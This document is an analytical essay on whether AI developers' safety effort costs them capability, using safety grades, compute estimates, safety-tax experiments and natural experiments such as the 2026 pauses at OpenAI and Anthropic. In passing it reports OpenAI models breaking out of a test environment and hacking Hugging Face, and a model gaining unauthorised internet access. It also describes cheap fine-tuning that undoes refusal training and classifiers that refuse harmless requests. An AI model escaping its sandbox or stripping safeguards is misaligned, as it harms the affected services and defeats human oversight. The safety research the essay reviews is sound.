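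According to the transcript, DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 H100-class chips. OpenAI was using about 87 times as many at the end of 2025, and xAI, the smallest of the five American developers in Epoch AI's estimates, was using about 31 times as many. Liang also says in the transcript that China does its work with a twentieth of America's computing power. These figures aren't very consistent, but any of them would mean a severe disadvantage.

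Liang was raising money, which gave him a reason to blame chips rather than his team. He also said that Chinese companies invest less capital. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they could not have matched American spending even without export controls. But chips seem to limit DeepSeek more than money does. It raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) in its first outside funding round, and Liang told investors that the purchasing department would be doing superbly to spend 20 billion of that in a year.

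### How followers make up for missing chips

Some restricted chips reach China anyway. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. US rules also generally allow Chinese companies to rent chips in data centres abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is a ceiling based on what American developers leave unused, and it is more than three times ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China, so the real number is probably much closer to the lower end. Smuggling and renting make it hard to adjust Chinese developers' scores for computing power, because nobody outside the companies knows how much each one uses.

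A developer can also get more out of the chips it has. In June 2026 the delivery company Meituan disclosed that it had trained a model called LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips. LongCat is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which consists of many specialised parts and uses only a few of them for each piece of text. It has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates about 48 billion at a time. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimate its training cost with a standard approximation, six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. For 35 trillion tokens, this comes to

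$$6 \times (48\times10^{9}) \times (35\times10^{12}) \approx 1.0\times10^{25}$$

operations, a thirty-third of what the model would need if every parameter were active.

The result was a competent model, well below the frontier. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham conclude that the controls slow Chinese developers and raise their costs, but increasingly affect how they design models more than whether they can build them. American developers can use the same techniques, though, and a company with fifty times as many chips also benefits from using each one better, so efficiency closes the gap only if the follower's efficiency improves faster.

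*Distillation* gives a follower an advantage that the leader can't have. A developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. The follower pays for the questions and a much shorter training run, whereas the leader had to pay for failed experiments, expert feedback and long training runs. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an American official calls distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers call it one factor among several.

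A follower that distils a leading model can have a good model with few chips, little research and hardly any safety work. This weakens the correlation between safety effort and capability, and makes carelessness look less harmful than it would be for a company at the front. Distillation also means that a developer that holds back a model loses sales but may slow the companies trailing it. While Anthropic held back Mythos in the spring, the general public couldn't use it and competitors had little chance to train on its answers.

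### Home regulation and safety grades

Chinese law requires companies to register public chatbots with the authorities and pass a security assessment, with much of the emphasis on illegal or politically sensitive content. The Future of Life Institute says the three Chinese developers' ratings largely reflect these rules, which probably raise their grades a little by making the companies do things they might otherwise skip. But the index also rewards companies for writing their own safety frameworks, and a company that leaves safety to the government has less reason to write one, so a Chinese developer could employ a large compliance staff and still get a D. The institute writes that deferring entirely to official guidance amounts to "complete passivity" towards the risks of highly advanced AI.

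Regulation can't fully explain their grades, because Z.ai and Alibaba scored almost twice as high as DeepSeek under the same laws. The institute credits Z.ai with building some safety research into its products and Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, but it lists no progress for DeepSeek.

The French company Mistral came last even though the European Union has some of the world's strictest AI rules. The EU's AI Act also applies to foreign companies that offer models in Europe, so OpenAI and Anthropic have the same duties there as Mistral. The Future of Life Institute reports that the five American developers published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, so European law may have raised their grades more than Mistral's. The institute also says that Mistral's leaders consistently downplay the risks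 of advanced AI.

Mistral also has the weakest model of the nine, but the United States has not cut France off from Nvidia's best chips. Its place at the bottom of both rankings therefore needs a different explanation from DeepSeek's, such as a lack of money.

### Comparing developers from the same country

If differences between countries produce the correlation, it should shrink or disappear among developers from the same country. It could even reverse, which statisticians call *Simpson's paradox*. Suppose that each unit of safety effort costs a developer one point of capability, and that developers in country A have six extra points because they can buy better chips:

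| Developer | Country | Safety effort | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 4 | 9 |
| 2 | A | 3 | 10 |
| 3 | B | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | B | 1 | 6 |

In each country, the more careful developer has the weaker model. But a straight line fitted to all four developers rises by 1.4 points of capability for each unit of safety effort, because the two most careful developers are both in the country with the chips. An analyst who ignored country would conclude that safety effort improves capability.

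The real figures show no such reversal. The next table uses the Summer 2026 grades and the ECI scores of the best models released by June 3. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but counts as American here because Google owns it. The table omits Mistral because no other European company received a grade.

| Group | Developers | Rank correlation | ECI points per grade point |
|---|---|---|---|
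| United States | 5 | 0.90 | 2.7 |
| China | 3 | 0.50 | about 5 |
| Both together | 8 | 0.88 | 3.9 |

Within both countries, developers with better grades tend to have better models. In a regression that gives each country its own baseline, each additional grade point is associated with 2.8 more ECI points, compared with 3.9 when country is left out. The difference between the two countries therefore accounts for a little over a quarter of the 3.9 points.

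The Chinese correlation means very little by itself, because three companies can be ranked in only six orders, and half of those give a correlation of at least 0.5. Including Moonshot would also change it. Moonshot's best model ranks between Alibaba's and Z.ai's, and if the reviewers had given Moonshot the lowest grade of the four, the correlation would be exactly zero. The American correlation is less likely to be luck, since only 5 of the 120 possible orders match the other ranking at least as closely.

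Comparing developers within a country removes only the influences that all of them share. Alibaba owns one of China's largest cloud businesses and can probably give its researchers far more chips than DeepSeek can, so computing power may also explain who leads inside China. Among the American developers, a small change in the estimated chip counts would be enough for computing power to explain the lead without safety effort. The absence of Simpson's paradox shows that chip controls and Chinese regulation aren't the whole reason for the correlation, but differences in computing power within each country, rather than safety effort, could account for the rest.

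### Why open models trail closed ones

Home country also overlaps with open release. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai publish their models' trained parameters, or weights, so anyone can download and run them. The leading American developers keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 ECI points. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.4 in April, a level that Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier.

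There are at least three possible reasons for this lag:

- Open release slows a developer down, because competitors get its advances for free.
- Developers that are already behind choose open release.
- A shortage of computing power causes both the lag and the choice.

Kimi K2 is probably the best example of the first. Moonshot's technical report describes an architecture similar to DeepSeek-V3's, which DeepSeek had published. In April 2026 a later version of Kimi scored almost two points higher than DeepSeek's new model, released the same week. Other companies can also run a published model and sell access to it without having paid for the research. In the leaked transcript, Liang says that open release has not left DeepSeek with less of anything and may even have helped it. DeepSeek sets its prices to recover the cost of its hardware in ten months, and those prices are apparently too low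 for others to profit from hosting its models. But Liang can't know how DeepSeek would have done with closed models. *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026) describes open release as part of a philosophy of "restraint", and restraint normally means giving something up.

There is good evidence that developers prefer to give away models that are no longer worth much. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b on August 5, 2025. Two days later it released GPT-5 but kept the weights private. GPT-5 scored more than nine ECI points higher. A company with the best model can charge a high price for access, while one with the fifth-best model may gain more from the users and goodwill that a free download attracts. Liang rejects this account of DeepSeek and promises to release even its strongest future models. That promise will be hard to judge until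 DeepSeek has a model that customers would pay a lot for.

The third explanation is that a shortage of chips both encourages a company to release its models openly and keeps those models behind the frontier. A company that can't serve many customers itself loses little by letting others run its models. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) argues that chip scarcity probably encouraged many of the innovations that Chinese developers have released openly. DeepSeek's behaviour in early 2025 fits this explanation. Liang says that when its chatbot suddenly became popular, the company did not try to keep the new users or make money from them, which a company with spare chips might have done.

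Comparing models within China helps separate the effect of openness from the effect of country. As of June 3, 2026, the best closed model in the world was 9.9 ECI points ahead of the best open-weight one. But China's best closed model, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, was only 1.8 points ahead of Kimi K2.6, and their confidence intervals overlap almost completely. Most of the gap between open and closed models is therefore a gap between American and Chinese developers. In 2025, Alibaba had an open-weight model (145.0) that scored about as well as its closed Qwen3-Max (144.2), which came out two months later. If open release slowed developers down a lot, the gap within China should be bigger. Open release could still have a smaller effect, and Chinese closed models may be better because their makers can learn from DeepSeek's and Moonshot's published work.

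### Why open release lowers safety grades

A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up most of its control over how people use the model. Anyone who downloads the weights can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests, using a small set of examples in which it complies. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, used one graphics chip and less than $200 to reduce the refusal rate of Meta's largest open model at the time to about 1 percent on two tests.

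Other safeguards don't apply to downloaded copies of a model. A closed developer can run a second model that screens questions and answers, ban users who misbehave, and withdraw a model that proves dangerous. The Future of Life Institute praises OpenAI for regularly reporting how it disrupts malicious use, and Google DeepMind for watermarks that help people recognise AI-generated content. DeepSeek could disrupt malicious use and watermark content on its own website, but not for copies running on other people's computers.

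Two companies could therefore spend the same share of their staff and chips on safety and get different grades because one publishes its weights. The lower grade may be fair, since an open-weight model can be easier to misuse. But it isn't evidence of less safety work, except where holding back a release counts as safety effort. If a shortage of chips leads developers to release their weights, it lowers both their grades and their capability, which adds to the correlation between the two even if safety effort plays no part.

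### Meta's move from Llama to Muse

Meta was for years the best-known American supporter of open release. Anyone could download its Llama models, including Llama 4 in April 2025. A year later it released Muse Spark but kept the weights private. Between the two releases, Meta's best ECI score rose by 21.6 points, when normal progress at the frontier would have been about 14, and its safety rank also rose. This closely fits the view that openness holds developers back.

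The order of events makes that explanation unlikely. A model's benchmark score is the same whether or not the company later publishes the weights. Keeping Muse Spark closed could help Meta's later models, by bringing in revenue or by keeping the details from competitors, but it can't have made Muse Spark more capable. At most, Meta may have spent more on building it because it expected to sell access.

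By then Meta had also rebuilt its AI lab with new leaders, expensive hires and more computing power, which is enough to explain a much better model. The switch also fits the idea that a company gives its models away while they trail competitors' models and charges for them once they are good enough to sell.

Meta's better safety grade also has several possible causes. The Future of Life Institute credits Meta with a more detailed safety framework and with rewards for people who find flaws that could lead to catastrophe. New leaders could have introduced both whether or not Meta kept releasing its best model's weights. Closing the weights probably helped too, because Meta can now monitor how people use that model and withdraw it. The index can't show how much each change contributed, since Meta made all of them between one spring and the next.

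## What can be measured inside a single developer

Meta changed its leaders, staff, chips and release policy at about the same time as its safety practices, so outsiders can't tell which change had which effect. Researchers inside a company can change one thing at a time, by adding a safety measure to one copy of a model and leaving another copy alone. Both copies have the same developer, chips, money, talent, founding purpose and home country, so none of these can explain a difference between them. Reverse causation is also impossible, because the researchers choose which copy gets the measure before either is scored.

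The comparison has four steps:

1. Save two copies of the same base model.
2. Add the safety measure to one copy. If the measure involves more training, the other copy should ideally get an equal amount of ordinary training, since any extra training can change a model.
3. Give both copies the same capability tests. Repeating the whole procedure a few times shows how much the scores vary by chance.
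4. Record what each copy costs to run and how often it refuses harmless requests.

The difference in test scores is the safety tax on capability. *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a way of training reasoning models, defines it as

$$\Delta = J(\theta)-J(\theta_0),$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the model's parameters before safety training, $\theta$ for those afterwards, and $J$ for performance on reasoning tests. If $\Delta$ is negative, its size is the tax. If it is zero or positive, the model has paid no tax.

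### What safety training does to capability

The best-known early example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI had about 40 contractors write good answers to users' requests and rank the answers that models gave, then trained GPT-3 to produce the kind of answer the contractors ranked highly. The resulting model did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including the reading tests SQuAD and DROP, the common-sense test HellaSwag, and translation from French to English.

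Ouyang and colleagues recovered much of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original text-prediction training into the new training. The model then beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still did worse on the reading tests and translation. The contractors liked its answers about as much as before. A simpler remedy, penalising the model more for drifting from its starting point, never fully restored the reading scores.

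The same training also made the model much more useful. The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size 85 percent of the time. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the user's text, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. The final training runs took less than 2 percent of the computation used to train GPT-3.

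The alignment training lowered InstructGPT's performance on the benchmarks but probably made it more useful to most customers. However, it mainly taught the model to follow instructions, including harmful ones. When users asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced more than GPT-3 did. The result is good evidence that training a model to follow instructions does more good than harm to its usefulness, but weaker evidence about training a model to refuse.

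Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, tested refusal training on reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They trained copies of an open model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses. They trained one copy on DirectRefusal, in which a short, fixed thought precedes each refusal, and another on SafeChain, which contains long chains of reasoning. The last column gives the share of 1,000 harmful test questions that got a harmful answer.

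| Version | AIME 2024 (competition maths) | GPQA (graduate-level science) | MATH500 (maths) | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it also halved the model's accuracy, leaving it below the 40.8 percent that its ancestor scored before any reasoning training. SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered average accuracy by about seven points. The seven-point figure is imprecise because nearly half of it comes from a three-question drop on AIME 2024, which has only 30 questions.

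The comparison also lacks a copy of the model trained on 1,000 harmless questions with equally short answers. Without one, it is hard to tell whether DirectRefusal damaged the model by training it to refuse or by training it to reason less.

Results from two other models show that the tax doesn't rise consistently with the safety gained. After SafeChain training, a DeepSeek model lost only one point on GPQA, while its harmful answers fell from 51 to 42 percent. A model called LIMO lost eight points and gave slightly more harmful answers than before. Huang and colleagues suspect that the DeepSeek model lost so little because a closely related model had generated the reasoning in SafeChain. The size of the tax may depend as much on how well the training data matches the model as on how much safety is gained.

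These training runs took 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips. A frontier developer spends far more effort on safety training and can presumably keep the losses lower. Academic researchers have reduced them too. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes several remedies, such as merging models, and concludes that a slight loss remains. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists newer ones, including a method that, during safety training, freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. *SAVeR²* (November 2026) selects training examples of moderate difficulty and rewards the model for meeting criteria that a program can check. Researchers are evidently still working on reducing the losses, at least in open models they can train themselves.

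### What a safeguard costs to run

Other safeguards leave the model as it is and add a second system to monitor it. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen requests and answers and block those that could help someone make, for example, chemical weapons. Because the model itself is unchanged, the main drawbacks are extra computing power and refusals of harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements of both for the first version, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports them for its successor.

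| | First version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing power when serving users | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Additional refusals | 0.38 in 100 requests | 0.05 in 100 harmless requests |

Most of the saving comes from checking in two stages. The first check needs very little computation because it reuses calculations the model already makes, and only suspicious conversations go on to a classifier that needs more. Anthropic measured the two versions on the traffic of different models, so the comparison in the table is not perfectly controlled. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the research paper on the newer version, reports a 40-fold reduction in computation compared with the team's own intermediate design, so better engineering clearly accounts for much of the saving.

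An average refusal rate can understate how often some customers are refused. Classifiers that look for dangerous chemistry probably block harmless questions from chemists more often than questions about tax law. A developer that sells mainly to chemists could lose business over a safeguard that most other users never notice.

A safety tax can fall by a factor of more than 20 from one version of a safeguard to the next. A developer that abandons a safeguard because its first version has a high tax may be doing so shortly before the tax would have become very small.

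### What the computing power would have done instead

The effect of running a classifier or a safety experiment on a developer's progress depends on what the chips would otherwise have done. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses the same division of chips among capability research, safety research and customers as Gan's paper on races. In both papers, a developer at full speed needs 18 months to reach AI that outperforms top experts.

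In the new model, the pace of progress rises with the square root of the computing power used for capability research. Total computing power doubles every six months, and better models do research faster. If capability research gets a constant share $x$ of the chips, the developer finishes after

$$T = 12\,\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{1.83}{\sqrt{x/0.5}}\right)\text{ months}.$$

The shares for safety and customers don't appear in the formula. Extra safety work therefore changes the date only if it takes chips from capability research:

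| Allocation | Capability research | Safety | Customers | Months to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50% | 5% | 45% | 18.0 |
| More safety, from customers' share | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 18.0 |
| More safety, from research's share | 40.2% | 14.8% | 45% | 19.2 |
| Half of research's share moved to safety | 25% | 30% | 45% | 22.1 |

Nearly tripling the safety share delays the developer by about five weeks if the increase comes out of the share for capability research, and not at all if it comes out of the share for serving customers. Even halving capability research delays the developer by only 4.1 months, partly because it has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages. If its chip supply didn't grow, the delay would be 7.5 months.

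The same formula can estimate the delay caused by the classifiers' overhead. Suppose a developer uses 45 percent of its chips to serve customers, screens all of that traffic, and takes the additional chips from capability research. An overhead of 23.7 percent would then take 10.7 percent of the developer's chips away from research and delay the finish by about six weeks. An overhead of 1 percent would delay it by about a day and a half.

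The result that customer-funded safety delays nothing doesn't depend on the particular numbers, but it depends on two assumptions. The first, taken from the paper on races, is that customers' payments don't affect how many chips the developer has. This may be reasonable for a year or two, since developers order most of their chips long in advance, but a company that kept turning customers away would eventually have less money for chips. The second is that safety research doesn't also improve capability. In some variants, Gan relaxes this by assuming that computing used for safety research improves capability a fifth as much as the same amount used for capability research. With that change, the research-funded delay in the table shrinks from 1.2 to 0.9 months, and customer-funded safety brings the finish forward by about six days.

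The length of the delay depends on the calibration. In the baseline, each percentage point taken from research adds a delay of 0.11 months. This falls to 0.08 months if progress responds less to computing power, and ranges from 0.07 to 0.15 months as the full-speed period goes from 9 to 36 months.

Gan's answer to where the computing power for safety should come from is even more sensitive to its assumptions. It depends on which source reduces the risk of catastrophe more for each unit of service that customers lose, and so on how much customers value extra service. In one variant, the computing power should come from capability research whenever that research uses more than 64 percent of a developer's total. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 62 percent of its computing costs in 2025, and at least 73 percent in the first half of 2026, were for uses other than serving paying customers,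 so the recommendation could change from one year to the next. The risk figures, which are the least certain, start from a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, which Gan takes from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project.

It is hard to find out what a real developer would otherwise do with the chips it uses for safety. Gan quotes Anthropic's stock market filing, which describes the company's computing power as "a single, fungible pool". In September 2026 Anthropic published some figures on how it uses this pool in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that the 6% estimate covers July 13 to 20. The estimate relies on best-effort labels of each job's purpose, and it doesn't show what the chips would otherwise have been used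 for. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports the company's own caution that safety research usually needs less computing power than frontier training, so its share of chips doesn't reflect the total effort.

### Why a safety tax is not a change in rank

Measurements of the overhead on one model or the delay in one company's schedule leave out other things that affect the company's place among rivals, most obviously staff time. The paper on the first Constitutional Classifiers has more than 40 authors, most of them at Anthropic, including its chief science officer. The 23.7 percent overhead doesn't include their work. Similarly, InstructGPT's small computing bill doesn't include the nine months that Leike recalls for GPT-3's alignment training.

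The effect on release dates is harder to account for, because a safeguard can make a release earlier as well as later. Sharma and colleagues developed the classifiers as part of Anthropic's commitments under its Responsible Scaling Policy. They measured the overhead against an unguarded model, which Anthropic might not have been willing to release. If the alternative was to delay the release, the classifiers could have helped Anthropic's commercial position even with an overhead of 23.7 percent.

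The experiments don't track customers over time either. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, but nobody randomly assigned customers to one or the other and compared their spending a year later. When a classifier blocks a chemist's question, the refusal rate is the same whether the chemist rephrases the question or cancels their subscription.

Rivals' reactions matter at least as much. If every developer adds a similar classifier, each takes on the overhead and none loses its place. Anthropic has published its method, which makes this more likely. An AI model typically holds first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index for seven weeks, so the five-week delay in Gan's model could easily change who leads, unless the nearest rival spends as long on the same work. Gan's model has only one developer and represents rivals by a fixed deadline, so it can't show whether the lead would change.

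### A randomised trial inside a company

A developer could measure some effects of safety reviews by experimenting on its own projects. It might list a few hundred planned projects, such as training experiments and new product features, and pair those of similar size and type. A coin toss would decide which project in each pair gets an additional safety review. The developer would then compare how long the projects in each group took, how much they improved its models, how many staff hours they used and how many problems appeared later. It should count every project in its assigned group, even if a manager skipped the review, because managers are most likely to skip reviews of urgent projects.

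A similar lottery could test Gan's distinction between the two sources of funding. Whenever a safety team needed more chips, a random draw would decide whether they came from capability research or from serving customers. After a year, the company would know how much research progress and revenue it had lost from each choice.

Such a trial needs many projects. By a standard rule of thumb, the number required in each group is about

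$$n = \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{d^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of project length and $d$ is the delay the company wants to be able to detect. If $\sigma$ is 30 days, detecting a ten-day delay takes 144 projects in each group, and detecting a five-day delay takes 576. Pairing similar projects reduces these numbers.

AI agents may make these measurements easier. IT之家 reports that by August 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was leading about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1 percent in February. A company can run the same agent on the same task twice, with an extra review in only one run. This is close to comparing two copies of a model, although it leaves out the effect of reviews on human researchers.

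The first obstacle is that projects share people and chips. Suppose a review delays one project by ten days, and that project's idle chips let an unreviewed project finish four days early. The trial would show a 14-day difference, although reviewing every project would delay each by only ten days. Assigning whole teams with their own chips would reduce this problem, but a company has far fewer teams than projects.

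The company can't responsibly skip the reviews of dangerous projects at random. It could give every project the normal review and randomise only an additional one, or restrict the trial to low-risk projects. Either way, it would learn little about the long evaluations and delays before the release of its most powerful model, which probably slow it down the most. Managers may also refuse to delay important work at random, particularly at a company that, in Mowshowitz's reading, expects to lose to its rivals unless AI soon takes over its research.

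The results of even a successful trial might never become public. The evaluator METR had unusually broad access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that competitors could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. Data on how quickly Anthropic's projects advance, and what slows them down, would probably stay secret for the same reason.

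The largest safety decisions also affect a whole company at once. When a developer pauses training or holds back its best model, there is no otherwise identical company that carried on as before to compare it with.

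## Natural experiments among AI developers

A company that pauses has no identical twin, but outside events sometimes create something close to one. Suppose an accident or a legal deadline forces one developer to do more safety work than it had planned, while a similar developer carries on as before. The difference between them afterwards is then an estimate of what the extra safety effort did. The year 2026 brought several candidates for such an event. To be usable, an event has to meet four conditions:

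1. It changes at least one developer's safety effort.
2. Its timing has nothing to do with how well the developer was doing or expected to do.
3. It affects the lead only through safety effort.
4. There is a comparison group of similar developers that the event leaves alone.

In an ideal case, a regulator would draw lots every January and require the chosen developers to use 10 percent of their chips for safety that year. Choosing the leading developers instead would violate the second condition, because leaders differ from the rest in other ways. If the regulator also fined the developers it chose, the fine itself could set them back. If every developer had to comply, there would be no comparison group.

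### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI paused work again from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The second pause covered both training and evaluation of the most capable models, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

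Anthropic chose to delay its next model although no incident had prompted it to. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes from Amodei's announcement. Anthropic postponed the model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, "by at least six weeks, from November to January". Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capability teams to safety work.

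The natural method for such events is *difference-in-differences*. The analyst measures how much the lead of the developer that paused changed, and subtracts the change at a developer that didn't:

$$\text{effect} = (L_{\text{paused, after}} - L_{\text{paused, before}}) - (L_{\text{other, after}} - L_{\text{other, before}}).$$

For example, suppose the developer that paused goes from 160 to 164 ECI points and the other goes from 157 to 163. The estimated effect of the pause is $4-6=-2$ points. The method assumes that both developers would have gained the same number of points without the pause, though they can start at different levels. Statisticians call this assumption *parallel trends*.

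The pauses clearly changed safety effort, but the main problem with using them as natural experiments is their timing. OpenAI said it paused in August because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. So it paused partly because it had built an unusually strong model. It had launched GPT-6 Astra by September 11, so someone who simply compared OpenAI before and after the pause would conclude that pausing leads to a big jump in capability.

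Incidents are a bit more promising, because their exact dates involve luck. A model that escaped in July might as easily have escaped in June or September. An analyst with weekly data could compare the weeks just before and just after an incident. But luck doesn't determine which companies have incidents, since a model has to be quite capable to break out of a test environment, and a careless company gives it more chances.

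Anthropic's timing looks worse in this respect. The company raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on November 19, and Amodei announced the delay 11 days later (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Karpf points out that Anthropic had just had two profitable quarters when Amodei first called for a slowdown in September. A company can most easily delay for six weeks when it has plenty of cash and a strong position. If Anthropic stays in front in 2027, its position in November may explain both the delay and the lead.

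The pauses may also have affected the lead through something other than safety effort. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in early September OpenAI was so short of chips for its customers that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Chips left idle by a paused training run could ease such a shortage and bring in revenue. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it used them that way.

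It is also hard to say when the extra safety effort ended. OpenAI now monitors more of its models' activity during training and testing, and estimates that this takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. That overhead continued after the two weeks. The company also moved safety and alignment work to its new, more secure systems first, so capability research may have restarted more slowly than the official length of the pause suggests.

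Rivals didn't carry on as before, either. Siddiqui writes that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, talked to staff about coordinating a pause with other developers, and Anthropic announced its own delay two months after OpenAI's second pause. Gan finds in the race model that when one developer slows to the pace that would be best for all of them together, its rivals slow down too, but only part of the way. Suppose a developer loses two points by pausing, and its rival reacts by slowing down enough to lose one. Difference-in-differences then gives an effect of −1, which correctly measures how far the developer fell behind its rival but understates the loss from pausing if the rival hadn't reacted.

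Both companies describe these decisions as a sacrifice. OpenAI writes that its security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman expected the shift towards safety to involve a sacrifice but thought it worthwhile. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The companies know their own schedules, so they are probably right that work took longer, but this doesn't show that they lost ground to competitors. A company that wants credit for its restraint also has a reason to describe it as a sacrifice.

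### Size thresholds in California and Europe

A legal threshold can avoid the timing problem because the law treats models on either side of it differently. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations. The model's developer must then test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million have its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework.

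*Regression discontinuity* makes use of such lines. If a university gives scholarships to applicants who score at least 80 on a test, those who scored 79 and 81 are probably similar in everything except the scholarship. Any sudden difference in their later careers is then likely to be its effect. For models trained with $C$ operations and a legal line at $c^*$, the estimate is

$$\text{effect} = \lim_{C\downarrow c^*} E[L\mid C] \;-\; \lim_{C\uparrow c^*} E[L\mid C],$$

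which is the expected capability just above the line minus the expected capability just below it. Larger models are generally more capable, but that does no harm as long as capability rises smoothly with size. Only a jump at the line counts.

Hardly any models are near the thresholds. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro took $9.7\times10^{24}$ operations to train, barely under the European threshold, and that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max took $1.5\times10^{25}$. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 149.7 on the ECI and Qwen3-Max scored 144.2, but this gap is not good evidence that European law holds developers back, because Qwen3-Max came out seven months earlier and the frontier gains about eight points in that time. The estimate for Qwen3-Max is also speculative, and an error of a few percent in the estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro would be enough to put it over the threshold.

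A developer can also choose which side of the threshold it falls on, whereas applicants can't set their own test scores. A company that wants to avoid the European duties can stop training at $9.9\times10^{24}$ operations. Economists check for this by looking for a cluster of cases just below a threshold. Here, that check would require far more models, with disclosed rather than estimated training compute.

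Even with enough models, crossing the line might change little at the companies people care most about. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how OpenAI meets its legal duties, says that the company's Preparedness Framework may go beyond those duties and "does not depend on specific legal compute thresholds". If OpenAI would do the same safety work on either side of the line, the threshold changes its paperwork but not its safety effort. The threshold could matter more to a smaller developer with no framework of its own. But leading models passed the European line of $10^{25}$ operations long ago. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, took an estimated $3.3\times10^{25}$. A good estimate of the effect at the $10^{25}$ line would therefore tell us about developers well behind the leaders.

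### The White House Accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Gan describes it as a commitment to four layers of safety controls and audits, with no penalties and no limit on how fast anyone develops AI. The White House has since said the signers will form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31.

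The five AI developers that signed the Accord face the same deadline, so none of them can serve as a control. However, the Accord requires much more change from some than from others. Anthropic has had a large safety team for years, while the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful one at xAI. An analyst could use this difference as an *instrumental variable*, meaning something that changes safety effort and is otherwise unrelated to the lead.

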